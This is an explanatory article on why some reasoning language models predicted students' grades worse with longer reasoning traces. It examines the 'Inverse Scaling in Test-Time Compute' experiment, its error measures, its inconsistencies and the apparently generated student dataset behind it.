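# Why longer reasoning can move language models from sensible assumptions to spurious correlations

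## Reasoning models, priors and spurious correlations

Some language models predict worse when they reason for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on predicting students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, several models relied less on study hours, the most informative fact, and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict grades far less well. Some models' error showed no clear trend as reasoning grew longer, and one model's error fell. Where longer reasoning made predictions worse, adding example students with their grades to the prompt largely removed the harm.

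### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and that intermediate text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. If $x$ is the prompt, $z_1, \dots, z_T$ are the tokens of the trace and $a$ is the answer, the probability of the whole output is

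$$p(z_1,\dots,z_T,a \mid x) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\right] p(a \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_T).$$

Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for every later token, including those of the answer. If a trace about a student's grade contains, around its 200th token, a remark that stress harms concentration, the model computes every later probability with that remark as part of its input, whether or not the remark was a good one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats the possible outputs as a tree, with the prompt at the root and the completed outputs as leaves. Each run follows one path through the tree, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different traces and answers.

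A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, rather than during training. Here it effectively means the length of the trace.

Users influence how long a model reasons by setting a reasoning budget, which can be a number of tokens or an effort level. *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, describes the token budget as a target that the model may stop well short of. Its passage on caching mentions that the service writes the budget into the prompt, so an experiment that changes the budget also slightly changes the model's input. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject token budgets and take effort levels instead. OpenAI's models also take effort levels, which range from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts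 every level. There is no fixed conversion between effort levels and token budgets, only conventions. For older Claude models, the evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, converts "low" effort to 4,096 tokens and "high" to 16,000.

The wording of the prompt can also influence reasoning length. Gema and colleagues combined a stated budget with phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", and told the model that it had to use all of its tokens, but they report only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length. Budget forcing is a blunter method that intervenes during generation. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning once the trace reaches a limit. To get a longer trace, it suppresses that marker and appends the word "Wait".

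### Why longer reasoning usually helps

In theory, long traces help with computation that has to happen in sequence. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it must produce a token. Written steps lift that limit because the model can use each intermediate token as what *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) calls "a kind of recurrent state". *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with $T$ written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve, while without them it can solve only a much narrower class. These theorems show what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but they don't guarantee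 that a trained model makes good use of its steps.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on 1,276 hard problems with a limit of about 32,000 reasoning tokens. The model solved 934 problems and hit the limit on 213. When Lorup let those 213 traces continue to 80,000 tokens, the model solved 32 more.

In the same study, Lorup also drew several traces for each problem and looked at pairs in which one trace was right and the other wrong. Here, by contrast, the shorter trace was right in 60% of the 387 pairs (95% interval 54 to 65%). Lorup concludes that a larger budget helps because it lets a long trace finish, and that length itself is not productive. That seems reasonable, although a trace may also run long because it went wrong early on.

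The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cut the output of vision-language models to 300 tokens. Scores generally fell on reasoning benchmarks but not on perception and hallucination benchmarks. Predicting a grade from a handful of lifestyle figures looks closer to the second group because a sensible weighted sum would be enough, and that takes few dependent steps. The theory therefore gives no particular reason to expect long reasoning traces to help.

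### Priors, zero-shot prompts and few-shot prompts

A prior is what a model assumes about a relationship before it sees any data from the task. The most important prior about grades is that study time predicts them. For example, a model might be asked to predict grades out of ten for two students who are alike except that one studies eight hours a day and the other four. If it predicts 8 for the first and 6.5 for the second, it is applying a prior, because nothing in the prompt connects hours with grades. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an explicit probability distribution that is updated with new data by a fixed rule. The term is used more loosely for language models, because researchers infer the prior from the model's predictions.

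A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. Gema and colleagues used prompts with zero, eight and sixteen examples, each giving one student's figures and real grade. With sixteen examples, a model can check its assumptions against the grades or just look for a similar student, but with none it has only its prior.

In a zero-shot prompt, a longer trace therefore adds no new evidence about the students. If the predictions change as the trace grows, the model must be applying different assumptions or weighing them differently. The idea that tired or stressed students get lower grades is also a prior, so the move away from reasonable priors that Gema and colleagues describe is a move from an assumption that fits their data well to others that fit it badly.

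### Measuring reliance and error

Two standard measures make "leans on study hours" and "predicts worse" precise. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that "correlation" can mean any observed relationship between two variables, or one specific measure of such a relationship. Pearson correlation is a measure of the specific kind. For $n$ pairs of values $(x_i, y_i)$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ it is

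$$r = \frac{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_{i}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Root mean square error (RMSE) compares predictions $\hat{y}_i$ with true values $y_i$:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}.$$

A lower result is better. The result is in the same units as the grade, and squaring makes large errors count more than small ones.

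Here are four invented students, with two invented sets of predictions.

| Student | Study hours | Sleep hours | True grade | Predictions that follow study | Predictions that follow sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Chloe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Dan | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Mean study time is 5 hours, so the deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The mean grade is 6.5, so the deviations are −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The products of the deviations add up to 8, and the squared deviations to 20 and 5, so $r = 8/\sqrt{20 \times 5} = 0.8$. For sleep and grades, the products of the deviations add up to 0.

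The predictions that follow study miss by one point each time, so their RMSE is 1. Those that follow sleep miss by 2, −1, 0 and −1, for an RMSE of $\sqrt{6/4} \approx 1.22$. Guessing 6.5 for all four students would give an RMSE of about 1.12. So giving weight to an uninformative feature can be worse than ignoring every feature.

Correlation can also describe the predictions themselves. The first set has a correlation of 0.89 with study hours and 0 with sleep, while the second has a correlation of 0 with study hours and 1 with sleep. Gema and colleagues used this method to trace what the models relied on, correlating each feature with the predicted grades at each reasoning budget.

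Each measure leaves something out. Adding two points to every prediction in the study column leaves its correlation with study hours at 0.89 but raises the RMSE from 1 to 2.24. Pearson correlation also misses curved relationships. If students who sleep 5, 7, 9 and 11 hours get grades of 6, 8, 8 and 6, then $r = 0$, even though sleep clearly helps predict their grades.

### What "spurious" can mean

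Writers use "spurious correlation" for at least three different things, and a feature can be spurious in one sense and perfectly sound in another.

A sample can show a correlation by chance even when the population has none. Suppose that whether a student's number is odd or even has nothing to do with their grade, and that a sample of four students has grades of 5, 6, 8 and 9, with two odd numbers and two even. There are six equally likely ways to distribute the odd and even numbers, and in two of them one group has the two high grades and the other has the two low ones. So one such sample in three shows a correlation of 0.95 or −0.95 between having an odd number and the grade, which the next sample will probably not repeat.

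In statistics, a spurious correlation usually means an **association without causation**, and the association may be entirely stable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* gives the example of tides and light at night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Suppose that 100 students who are keen on school have an average grade of 8, and 100 who are not have an average of 6. 80 of the keen students and 20 of the others have a library card, but the card has no effect on grades. Students with a card then average 7.6, and those without one average 6.4. Handing out more cards would not change grades, but someone who cannot observe keenness can predict grades better by looking at who has a card.

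**An association may add nothing once a better feature is known, even if the association is causal.** Suppose that a quiet room at home leads students to study more, and affects grades in no other way. Students who study six hours average 8 and those who study three average 6, with or without the room. If 80 of 100 students with a quiet room study six hours and the rest study three, against 30 of 100 without one, the two groups average 7.6 and 6.6. The room causes this one-point gap, but knowing about it doesn't improve a prediction that already uses study hours. If a predictor adds half a point for a quiet room to the correct average for study time, its predictions for students with a quiet room will be half a point too high on average.

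The literature often conflates these meanings. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject in machine learning, defines a spurious correlation as one that is either coincidental or due to an outside variable, which covers both chance and missing causation. A correlation can be useful for prediction without being causal, as the library card shows. Problems arise when a predictor relies on an association that does not hold, or does not help, in the cases it has to predict. This is the useful meaning of "spurious" for the grades task. Research on shortcut learning studies the same problem in networks that learn such associations from their training data.

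In the zero-shot version of the task, the model is given no grades, so the correlation between sleep and predicted grade comes from the model's own assumptions rather than from a chance pattern in a sample of students.

### Inverse scaling

Inverse scaling means that performance falls as a resource grows. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* writes $G(B)$ for the average score that a system achieves with a test-time budget $B$. Inverse scaling over some range then means that $G(B_2) < G(B_1)$ even though $B_2 > B_1$. When the measure is RMSE, where lower is better, inverse scaling means that the error rises with the budget. Researchers first studied the effect for model size. Gema and colleagues recount that larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain tasks.

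The term describes how a model behaves on a given task under a given prompt. When Gema and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use up increasingly large reasoning budgets, it got better at logic puzzles but worse at predicting grades when the prompt included no solved examples.

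## The student-grades experiment

Gema and colleagues looked for inverse scaling and at first found very little. Longer reasoning hardly changed accuracy on four standard sets of arithmetic word problems. On tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, scores mostly stayed flat or rose as reasoning grew longer. The team therefore designed its own tasks to produce the effect, including the grades task, which it built from real-world data. Such tasks can show that longer reasoning sometimes does harm, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens in everyday use.

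### The records and the prompt

The data come from "Lifestyle Factors and Their Impact on Students", a dataset published on the data-sharing site Kaggle on 10 April 2025. University students filled in an online survey about the academic year from August 2023 to May 2024. Gema and colleagues selected 500 of these students as test cases and used each in three prompts, with zero, eight and sixteen examples, for a total of 1,500 prompts.

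This is one of the test records:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Student number | 1308 |
| Study, hours per day | 9.5 |
| Extracurricular activities, hours per day | 2.5 |
| Sleep, hours per day | 5.4 |
| Social life, hours per day | 5.5 |
| Physical activity, hours per day | 1.1 |
| Stress level | High |
| Gender | Female |
| Grade (hidden from the model) | 8.98 |

The five figures for hours add up to 24, so a student who studies more has to do less of something else.

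The prompt contains a request to "please predict the value of Grades for the student between 0 and 10" and an instruction to reply with the answer alone, so any working has to go into the reasoning trace. In the paper's appendix, the few-shot example opens with a note on the survey and the students who took it, while the zero-shot example goes straight to the request. Without the note or any grades, a zero-shot model has to guess even what a typical grade is.

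### Nine models from early 2025

Three of the models came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) and three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3). The other three, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, have open weights, so the team could run them on its own hardware. Their developers released all nine between January and May 2025, and the results may not carry over to later models.

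The team tested a quantized version of R1 that stores each of the model's weights in 4 bits. This saves a lot of memory but makes the weights less precise, so the full model might have done somewhat better or worse.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software draws each token. If $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the software draws that token with probability

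$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

Gema and colleagues ran the Claude and OpenAI models at a temperature of 1.0 and the open-weight models at 0.6, the recommended value for them. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at 1.0, they have probabilities of about 66% and 34% at 0.6.

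### Three ways to vary the length of reasoning

In the controlled setup, the researchers told each model how much to reason. For Claude and the open-weight models, they wrote a token budget of up to 16,384 into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the question, along with the order "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For OpenAI's models, they set the built-in effort level to low, medium or high. Gema and colleagues add in the journal version that different models used different numbers of tokens when given identical prompts.

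The controlled setup also includes a reasoning budget of zero for the models that allow it. The researchers switched off Claude's thinking mode and gave the open-weight models an empty reasoning section, so that they went straight to the answer. They also replaced the system prompt with one that begins "Don't think. Directly provide your answer". OpenAI's models didn't allow a budget of zero, so their shortest setting is low effort.

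The step from 0 to 1,024 tokens is therefore a different kind of change from the later ones. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 changes a number in the prompt and perhaps a phrase such as "think harder", while going from 0 to 1,024 also changes the model's mode and most of its instructions. A budget of zero also doesn't always prevent reasoning. In one few-shot example with a budget of zero, Opus 4 compared the student with three others in its visible answer before giving a grade, though in the zero-shot example it gave only a number.

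In the natural setup, the researchers removed every mention of a budget. The system prompt begins "Use a thinking process to analyze the problem step-by-step", and the model decides when to stop. Differences in length then come from chance variation between runs on the same prompt. This setup avoids telling the model to use up tokens, which might itself affect its answers, but the researchers can't control the range of lengths. The setup also has no condition without reasoning.

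In the cautioned setup, the prompt gives a thinking budget of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens but adds, "You don't need to use all of your thinking budget before answering". This softer wording reduced the harm from longer reasoning for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

The prompts also differ in a small way unrelated to length. The controlled prompt tells the model to select its answer "from the provided options", although a grades question has no options, while the natural and cautioned prompts just ask for an answer. This difference seems unlikely to matter much.

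### Grouping the predictions

In the controlled setup, Gema and colleagues ran every prompt three times at each budget. They grouped the predictions by requested budget and plotted each group's average error against the average number of tokens the model actually wrote. With 500 students and three runs, each zero-shot point is based on 1,500 predictions. Every point covers the same students, so no budget can show a higher error just because its sample included harder cases.

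The natural setup has no budgets to group responses by, so it needs a different method. Suppose a model writes longer traces for students with unusual habits, whose grades are also harder to predict. Comparing long traces with short ones would then make long reasoning look harmful even if it had no effect. To avoid this, the researchers sampled five responses for each student and ranked them from shortest to longest. One point on the plot averages over the shortest response for every student, the next over the second shortest, and so on.

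For example, a model might write 300, 350, 400, 500 and 600 tokens about one student and 900, 1,000, 1,200, 1,500 and 2,000 about another. The first point combines the traces of 300 and 900 tokens, and the last those of 600 and 2,000. Every point includes each student once. Each point is based on only 500 predictions, a third as many as in the controlled setup, so the natural results have more random error.

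The token counts are not quite comparable between companies. OpenAI's service reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, and for the open-weight models the researchers counted the tokens in the trace. They had no token counts for Claude, so they ran its traces through the tokenizer of o1, an OpenAI model. This gives a reasonable estimate of how a Claude model's traces grew, but a 2,000-token trace from Claude and one from o3 may not be equally long by either company's own count.

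### How they scored the error

The main measure is RMSE, which the plots show with a minus sign, so a falling line means worse predictions. Gema and colleagues limited the values to between 0 and 1,000 because R1 sometimes answered with the student's number instead of a grade. On the ten-point grade scale, an answer of 1308 for the student in the table above would be off by about 1,299 points.

This limit gives a clue to how they computed the measure. If they had taken a single RMSE over all 500 students, a few such answers would not have brought it anywhere near 1,000. One miss of 1,299 among 500 otherwise perfect predictions gives an RMSE of about 58. So they probably scored each prediction separately and averaged the results. The RMSE of a single prediction is

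$$\sqrt{(\hat{y}-y)^2} = |\hat{y}-y|,$$

and the average of these values is the mean absolute error, which does not give large misses extra weight. For two predictions that miss by 0 and 2 points, the mean absolute error is 1 and the RMSE is 1.41. If that is what happened, the published values are somewhat lower than a true RMSE would be, and a budget that produces a few very bad predictions looks less harmful than it would by the usual formula.

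A limit of 1,000 is also very loose for grades out of ten. On this reading, a single student number above 1,010 among 1,500 predictions raises the average error by $1000/1500 \approx 0.67$, which is large when the plots for the open-weight models only go up to about 1.4. But one such answer would also raise the standard error of that average by about 0.67, and the difference between budgets would no longer look clear. Stray student numbers are therefore unlikely to explain the clear decline that the researchers report for R1 in the controlled setup.

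### Results by model

The researchers sorted each model's results by a fixed rule. They call a trend inverse or positive if the error changes by more than 0.05 and the confidence intervals do not overlap. If the error changes by more than 0.05 but the intervals overlap, they call the trend noisy, and if it changes by less than 0.05, flat. These are their zero-shot results, with "worse" for inverse scaling and "better" for positive scaling:

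| Model | Controlled setup | Natural setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Worse | Worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Noisy | Noisy |
| Claude Opus 4 | Worse | Noisy |
| o3-mini | Worse | Worse |
| o4-mini | Noisy | Flat |
| o3 | Noisy | Flat |
| Qwen3-32B | Better | Noisy |
| QwQ-32B | Noisy | Noisy |
| DeepSeek R1 | Worse | Noisy |

Longer reasoning clearly made predictions worse in six of the eighteen combinations of model and setup, and clearly improved them in one. The other eleven show no clear trend. Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse in both setups, so they are the best evidence that the effect does not depend on telling the model to use up its budget. Results also varied among models from the same company. OpenAI's o3-mini got worse, while its o3 and o4-mini did not clearly change. Qwen3-32B improved in the controlled setup, while results for QwQ-32B, from the same team, were noisy.

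A model is labeled "noisy" when its error moved by more than 0.05 but the intervals were too wide to rule out chance by the researchers' rule, so reasoning length may still have had an effect. This label is more likely in the natural setup because each point is based on fewer predictions. If all the predictions were independent, the intervals would be about $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times as wide as those in the controlled setup. The real figure is probably lower, because three predictions for the same student provide less information than predictions for three different students.

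The errors are modest. For the Claude and OpenAI models, the scales on the controlled plots run from roughly 0.5 to 0.9 grade points, and that range also includes the few-shot results, which are better. So longer reasoning probably raises these models' average error by at most a few tenths of a point. For the open-weight models, the scales go up to about 1.4.

Predictions for individual students can change much more than the average. In the zero-shot example in the appendix, Opus 4's prediction fell by more than two points between the shortest and longest reasoning budgets. All 500 students come from one survey. The confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about these students and the model's random draws, so they don't show whether longer reasoning would hurt predictions in a different dataset.

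### What the predictions followed

Gema and colleagues show the correlations between the features and the predicted grades as heatmaps, which are tables with colours for the numbers. The one for Opus 4 in the controlled, zero-shot setup has six columns of predictions, which match a budget of zero and the five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens:

| Correlation with | Real grades | 0 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
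|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Physical activity | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.53 | −0.54 | −0.52 |
| Stress level | 0.58 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| Real grades | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Without a reasoning trace, Opus 4 tended to give higher grades to students who studied more, though this correlation was weaker than in the real grades. At the longest budget, the correlation with study hours fell by about half, and the correlation with sleep almost doubled. In the real grades, the correlation with sleep is close to zero and has the opposite sign. The correlation between predicted and real grades (bottom row) fell from an already weak 0.30 to 0.14, so the predictions at long budgets barely distinguished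 good students from weak ones.

Stress has a correlation of 0.58 with real grades, which makes it the second most informative of the four features. Gema and colleagues list it with sleep among the "less predictive" features, though it is less predictive only than study hours. In this survey, students under more stress tend to have higher grades. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions were barely correlated with stress, and with reasoning the correlation became slightly negative. The mistake here is assuming the wrong direction for the relationship, rather than using a feature that carries no information.

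**Most of the shift happens as soon as the model starts to reason.** The correlation with sleep rises by 0.27, and 0.23 of that rise comes between 0 and 1,024 tokens. The correlation with study hours falls by 0.21, including 0.13 over the same step. From 2,048 tokens onwards, no row varies by more than 0.05, although the budget grows eightfold. Gema and colleagues write that the problem becomes "progressively worse with extended reasoning", which fits the first two steps much better than the rest. The later columns may be so similar partly because the traces grew less than the budgets did. The demo on the project page compares no reasoning with the maximum budget, so it cannot show where between them the change happened.

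This may explain why Opus 4 got clearly worse in the controlled setup but not in the natural one. Every response in the natural setup includes reasoning, so a change that comes mostly from starting to reason would not show up. This can't be the whole explanation for every model, though, because o3-mini always reasoned in both setups and its predictions still got worse as its traces grew.

The heatmaps for other models are less regular. Gema and colleagues report that, as the reasoning budget grows, the correlation between predicted and real grades falls steadily for the Claude models. For o3 it follows a U shape and is very low at the smallest budget, and for R1 it falls, rises and falls again. They still find the same general bias towards sleep and stress in these models.

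They conclude that the change of focus explains the inverse scaling. For Opus 4, the two clearly occur together and are very likely related. But a heatmap can't explain the whole change in error, because correlations don't show whether a model's predictions are too high or too low overall. The features are also linked because students' activities must fit into a 24-hour day. If a model starts to predict lower grades for students who are more physically active, its predictions can become more correlated with sleep even if it gives sleep no more weight than before.

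### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The abstract states without qualification that "models shift from reasonable priors to spurious correlations". In the section on the grades task, Gema and colleagues are more careful and describe the zero-shot results as mixed. They also classify some of the same results differently in the summary table, in the captions and in the appendices:

| Model and setup | Summary table | Other descriptions in the paper |
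|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, controlled | Noisy | Worse, in an appendix |
| Sonnet 4, natural | Noisy | Worse, in an appendix |
| Opus 4, natural | Noisy | Worse, in a caption and an appendix |
| o3, controlled | Noisy | Worse, in a caption and an appendix |
| o3, natural | Flat | Weak U shape, in a caption and an appendix |
| R1, natural | Noisy | Better, in a caption |

The appendices and the summary table differ on Sonnet 4. According to the appendices, all three Claude models show inverse scaling in the controlled, natural and cautioned setups. In the summary table, only Sonnet 3.7 shows it in both the controlled and natural setups.

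The paper also has smaller discrepancies. The main text lists o3-mini among both the models with consistent inverse scaling and those with partial inverse scaling. R1's decline in the controlled setup is "partial" in the main text and "pronounced" in an appendix. According to one appendix, solved examples remove the problem for all models, but according to another, o3-mini is an exception. Gema and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in July 2025, and they still put o3-mini in both groups in the version published that December in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

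Many of these conflicts probably arise because a caption describes which way a line slopes, while the table applies a threshold, so a line can slope downwards and still count as noisy. The table is the better guide because it applies the same rule to every model. It also gives the more cautious picture of how widespread the harm is.

The rule depends on the confidence intervals, but the paper describes the error bars in two ways. Gema and colleagues call them 95% confidence intervals in the captions to the grades plots, and write in the appendix on plotting that the error bars for RMSE show the standard error of the mean. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, so it is nearly twice as wide as a bar showing one standard error either side.

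The width of the error bars can change how a result is classified. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's average error is 0.70 at the shortest budget and 0.78 at the longest, each with a standard error of 0.025. The 95% intervals run from 0.651 to 0.749 and from 0.731 to 0.829, so they overlap and the result counts as noisy. Bars of one standard error would run from 0.675 to 0.725 and from 0.755 to 0.805, and because these don't overlap, the same result would count as inverse scaling.

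If the two averages are independent and have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between the averages reaches about 2.8 times its own standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 0.6% of the time. Bars of one standard error stop overlapping when the difference reaches about 1.4 times its standard error, which chance would produce about 16% of the time. If the researchers used 95% intervals, as their rule implies, the six cases of harm passed a strict test, and some of the noisy results may also be real effects. If they used one-standard-error bars, the weaker cases of harm could be due to chance.

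## Which student features carry information, and where the extra error comes from

In the grades data, study hours are the only feature that helps much with prediction. Sleep has almost no relationship with grades. Stress and physical activity are correlated with grades, but only because both are tied to study hours. A model that already uses study hours should therefore ignore the other features. Claude Opus 4 relied on them even without reasoning, and relied on them more when it reasoned.

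### Where the records come from

An older file on Kaggle, from 2024, appears to contain the same 2,000 records as the file that Gema and colleagues used, with grade point averages (GPAs) out of four instead of grades out of ten. Du (2025), in *Research on the Influencing Factors of GPA Based on Multiple Linear Regression*, analysed the older version. The two files match closely:

| | GPA file | Grades file |
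|---|---|---|
| Records | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Lowest, median and highest result | 2.24, 3.11, 4.00 | 5.6, 7.78, 10 |
| Median study hours | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Median sleep hours | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Median hours of physical activity | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Multiplying the GPAs by 2.5 gives the grades. The individual grades in Gema and colleagues' appendix fit this too. For example, 8.98 is 3.59 × 2.5, rounded to two decimals. Only about 40% of the two-decimal grades between 5.6 and 10 match a two-decimal GPA multiplied by 2.5 and rounded, but all five distinct grades in the appendix do. That would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

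The newer file also has a gender column, which has no relationship with grades. The descriptions of the two files give the same survey period but different participants. Du's students are mainly from India, while the prompt that Gema and colleagues used places the students in Lisbon.

The data don't look much like survey answers. Study hours and sleep hours are both spread almost evenly between 5 and 10. A uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.44$, and the actual figures are 1.42 for study and 1.46 for sleep. In a real survey, most answers would probably cluster around a typical value, and at least a few students would report studying less than five hours a day. Study and sleep hours also have a correlation of only 0.03, although more time spent on one leaves less for the other.

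Physical activity is even stranger, averaging 4.3 hours a day and reaching 13 for some students. The five activities always total exactly 24 hours, which leaves no time for meals or travel. Someone seems to have filled in the other four activities and assigned the rest of the day to physical activity.

A short program that draws random numbers could produce figures like these, though that doesn't prove anyone wrote one. If someone did, the strong link between study and grades and the lack of a link between sleep and grades both reflect the programmer's choices.

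### How much each feature adds

Du reports these correlations with GPA across all 2,000 records:

| Feature | Correlation with GPA |
|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 |
| Stress level | 0.55 |
| Physical activity | −0.34 |
| Social time | −0.09 |
| Extracurricular activities | −0.03 |
| Sleep hours | −0.004 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one variable that a straight line based on the other can explain. Study hours alone explain $0.7344^2 \approx 53.9\%$ of the variance in GPA. Du's regression with all the features explained 54.1%, so the five extra features add about 0.2 percentage points.

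Du also concludes that more sleep lowers GPA, but the second regression behind this claim can't be right. Its typical error is 0.43 points, while GPA has a standard deviation of 0.30. A regression fitted to GPA should not do worse than guessing the average, so this one was probably fitted to the stress scores by mistake.

On a ten-point grade scale, a straight line based on study hours has a typical error of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.75 for always guessing the average. More complicated methods don't seem to do better. Karagozlu, Jazayeri and Adalier (2026), in *Healthy habits, healthy minds*, trained three machine-learning methods on the five activities. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions were off by 0.176 GPA points on average, or 0.44 points on the ten-point scale. Much of the variation in grades is unrelated to anything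 in the record.

According to the dataset's description, the stress level is derived from study and sleep hours, so it adds no separate information. Karagozlu and colleagues scored stress as 0, 1 or 2, and their random forest predicted it with an average error of only 0.016. They found that predicted stress starts to rise above about six hours of study, jumps above eight, and is high for students who sleep less than six hours. They treat these thresholds as a finding about healthy workloads.

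A simple rule would explain the same thresholds: stress is high if a student studies for more than eight hours or sleeps for less than six, low if the student studies for less than six hours and sleeps for at least six, and moderate otherwise. With study and sleep spread evenly between 5 and 10 hours, this rule would label 52% of students as having high stress, 32% moderate and 16% low. The actual shares are 51%, 34% and 15%, so the random forest probably just learned the formula that produced the labels.

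Under this rule, about three quarters of the students with high stress have that label because they study for more than eight hours. This explains why the median grade rises with stress, from 7.05 for low stress to 7.55 for moderate and 8.18 for high. A model that lowers its prediction for a stressed student is therefore adjusting it in the wrong direction. But a model that has already accounted for study hours should not raise its prediction either, because the stress label adds no further information.

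The correlations support this. If a feature is related to grades only through study hours, its correlation with grades should be close to its correlation with study hours multiplied by 0.73, the correlation between study hours and grades. For stress, that gives 0.74 × 0.73 = 0.54, and the actual figure is 0.55. For physical activity, it gives −0.49 × 0.73 = −0.36, and the actual figure is −0.34. Students who exercise more get lower grades in this file because they have less time to study.

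### What weight Opus 4 gave each feature

In a heatmap, a model can seem to rely on sleep when it is really penalising physical activity. If a predictor subtracted a tenth of a point for every hour of activity and ignored everything else, its predictions would still have a correlation of 0.47 with sleep in these records.

Du's correlations between the features make it possible to separate them. Let $R$ be the table of correlations among the features, and $c$ the list of correlations between each feature and the predictions. The weights of the straight-line formula that best reproduces the predictions are then

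$$\beta = R^{-1}c.$$

Each weight is how many standard deviations the prediction changes when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features in the formula stay the same. The following estimates combine Du's figures with the Opus 4 heatmap, and neither paper reports them. The column for real grades uses only Du's figures.

| Weight on | Real grades | No reasoning | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
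|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sleep hours | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Physical activity | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Stress level | 0.00 | −0.41 | −0.49 | −0.40 |

Without reasoning, study hours had by far the largest weight. At the longest reasoning budget, this weight was about half as large, and the weight on sleep had more than doubled. These two changes are consistent with the shift from study hours to sleep and stress that Gema and colleagues describe.

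The weight on stress does not fit the paper's description. On these estimates, Opus 4 mistakenly penalised stress heavily even without reasoning, and by about the same amount at the longest budget. This does not show in the heatmap because stressed students also study more, so the penalty for stress and the credit for study nearly cancel out. The weight on physical activity changed much more, from almost none without reasoning to clearly negative with it. The estimates also show a shift towards sleep.

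To check the estimates, we can multiply each weight by that feature's correlation with real grades and add up the results. The sum should equal the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and real grades. The sums are 0.31, 0.21 and 0.15 for the three budgets, and the heatmap shows 0.30, 0.20 and 0.14.

The estimates are rough. Du's correlations come from all 2,000 records rather than the 500 test students. The formula assumes straight-line relationships and leaves out social time and extracurricular activities. The change in the weight on stress from −0.41 to −0.49 and back is too small to mean much. The calculation also covers only one of the nine models.

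### Three predictions for student 471

Gema and colleagues illustrate the shift with Student 471, whose real grade is 7.3. He studies for 6.2 hours a day, sleeps for 6.4, spends 0.9 on extracurricular activities and 1.5 on his social life, and is physically active for 9. His stress level is moderate.

In the full dataset, each extra hour of study goes with 0.385 more grade points. A line with this slope through the median student, who studies for 7.4 hours and has a grade of 7.78, predicts

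$$7.78 + 0.385 \times (6.2 - 7.4) \approx 7.3.$$

The close match is partly luck, since the line usually misses by about half a point. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with a budget of 16,384.

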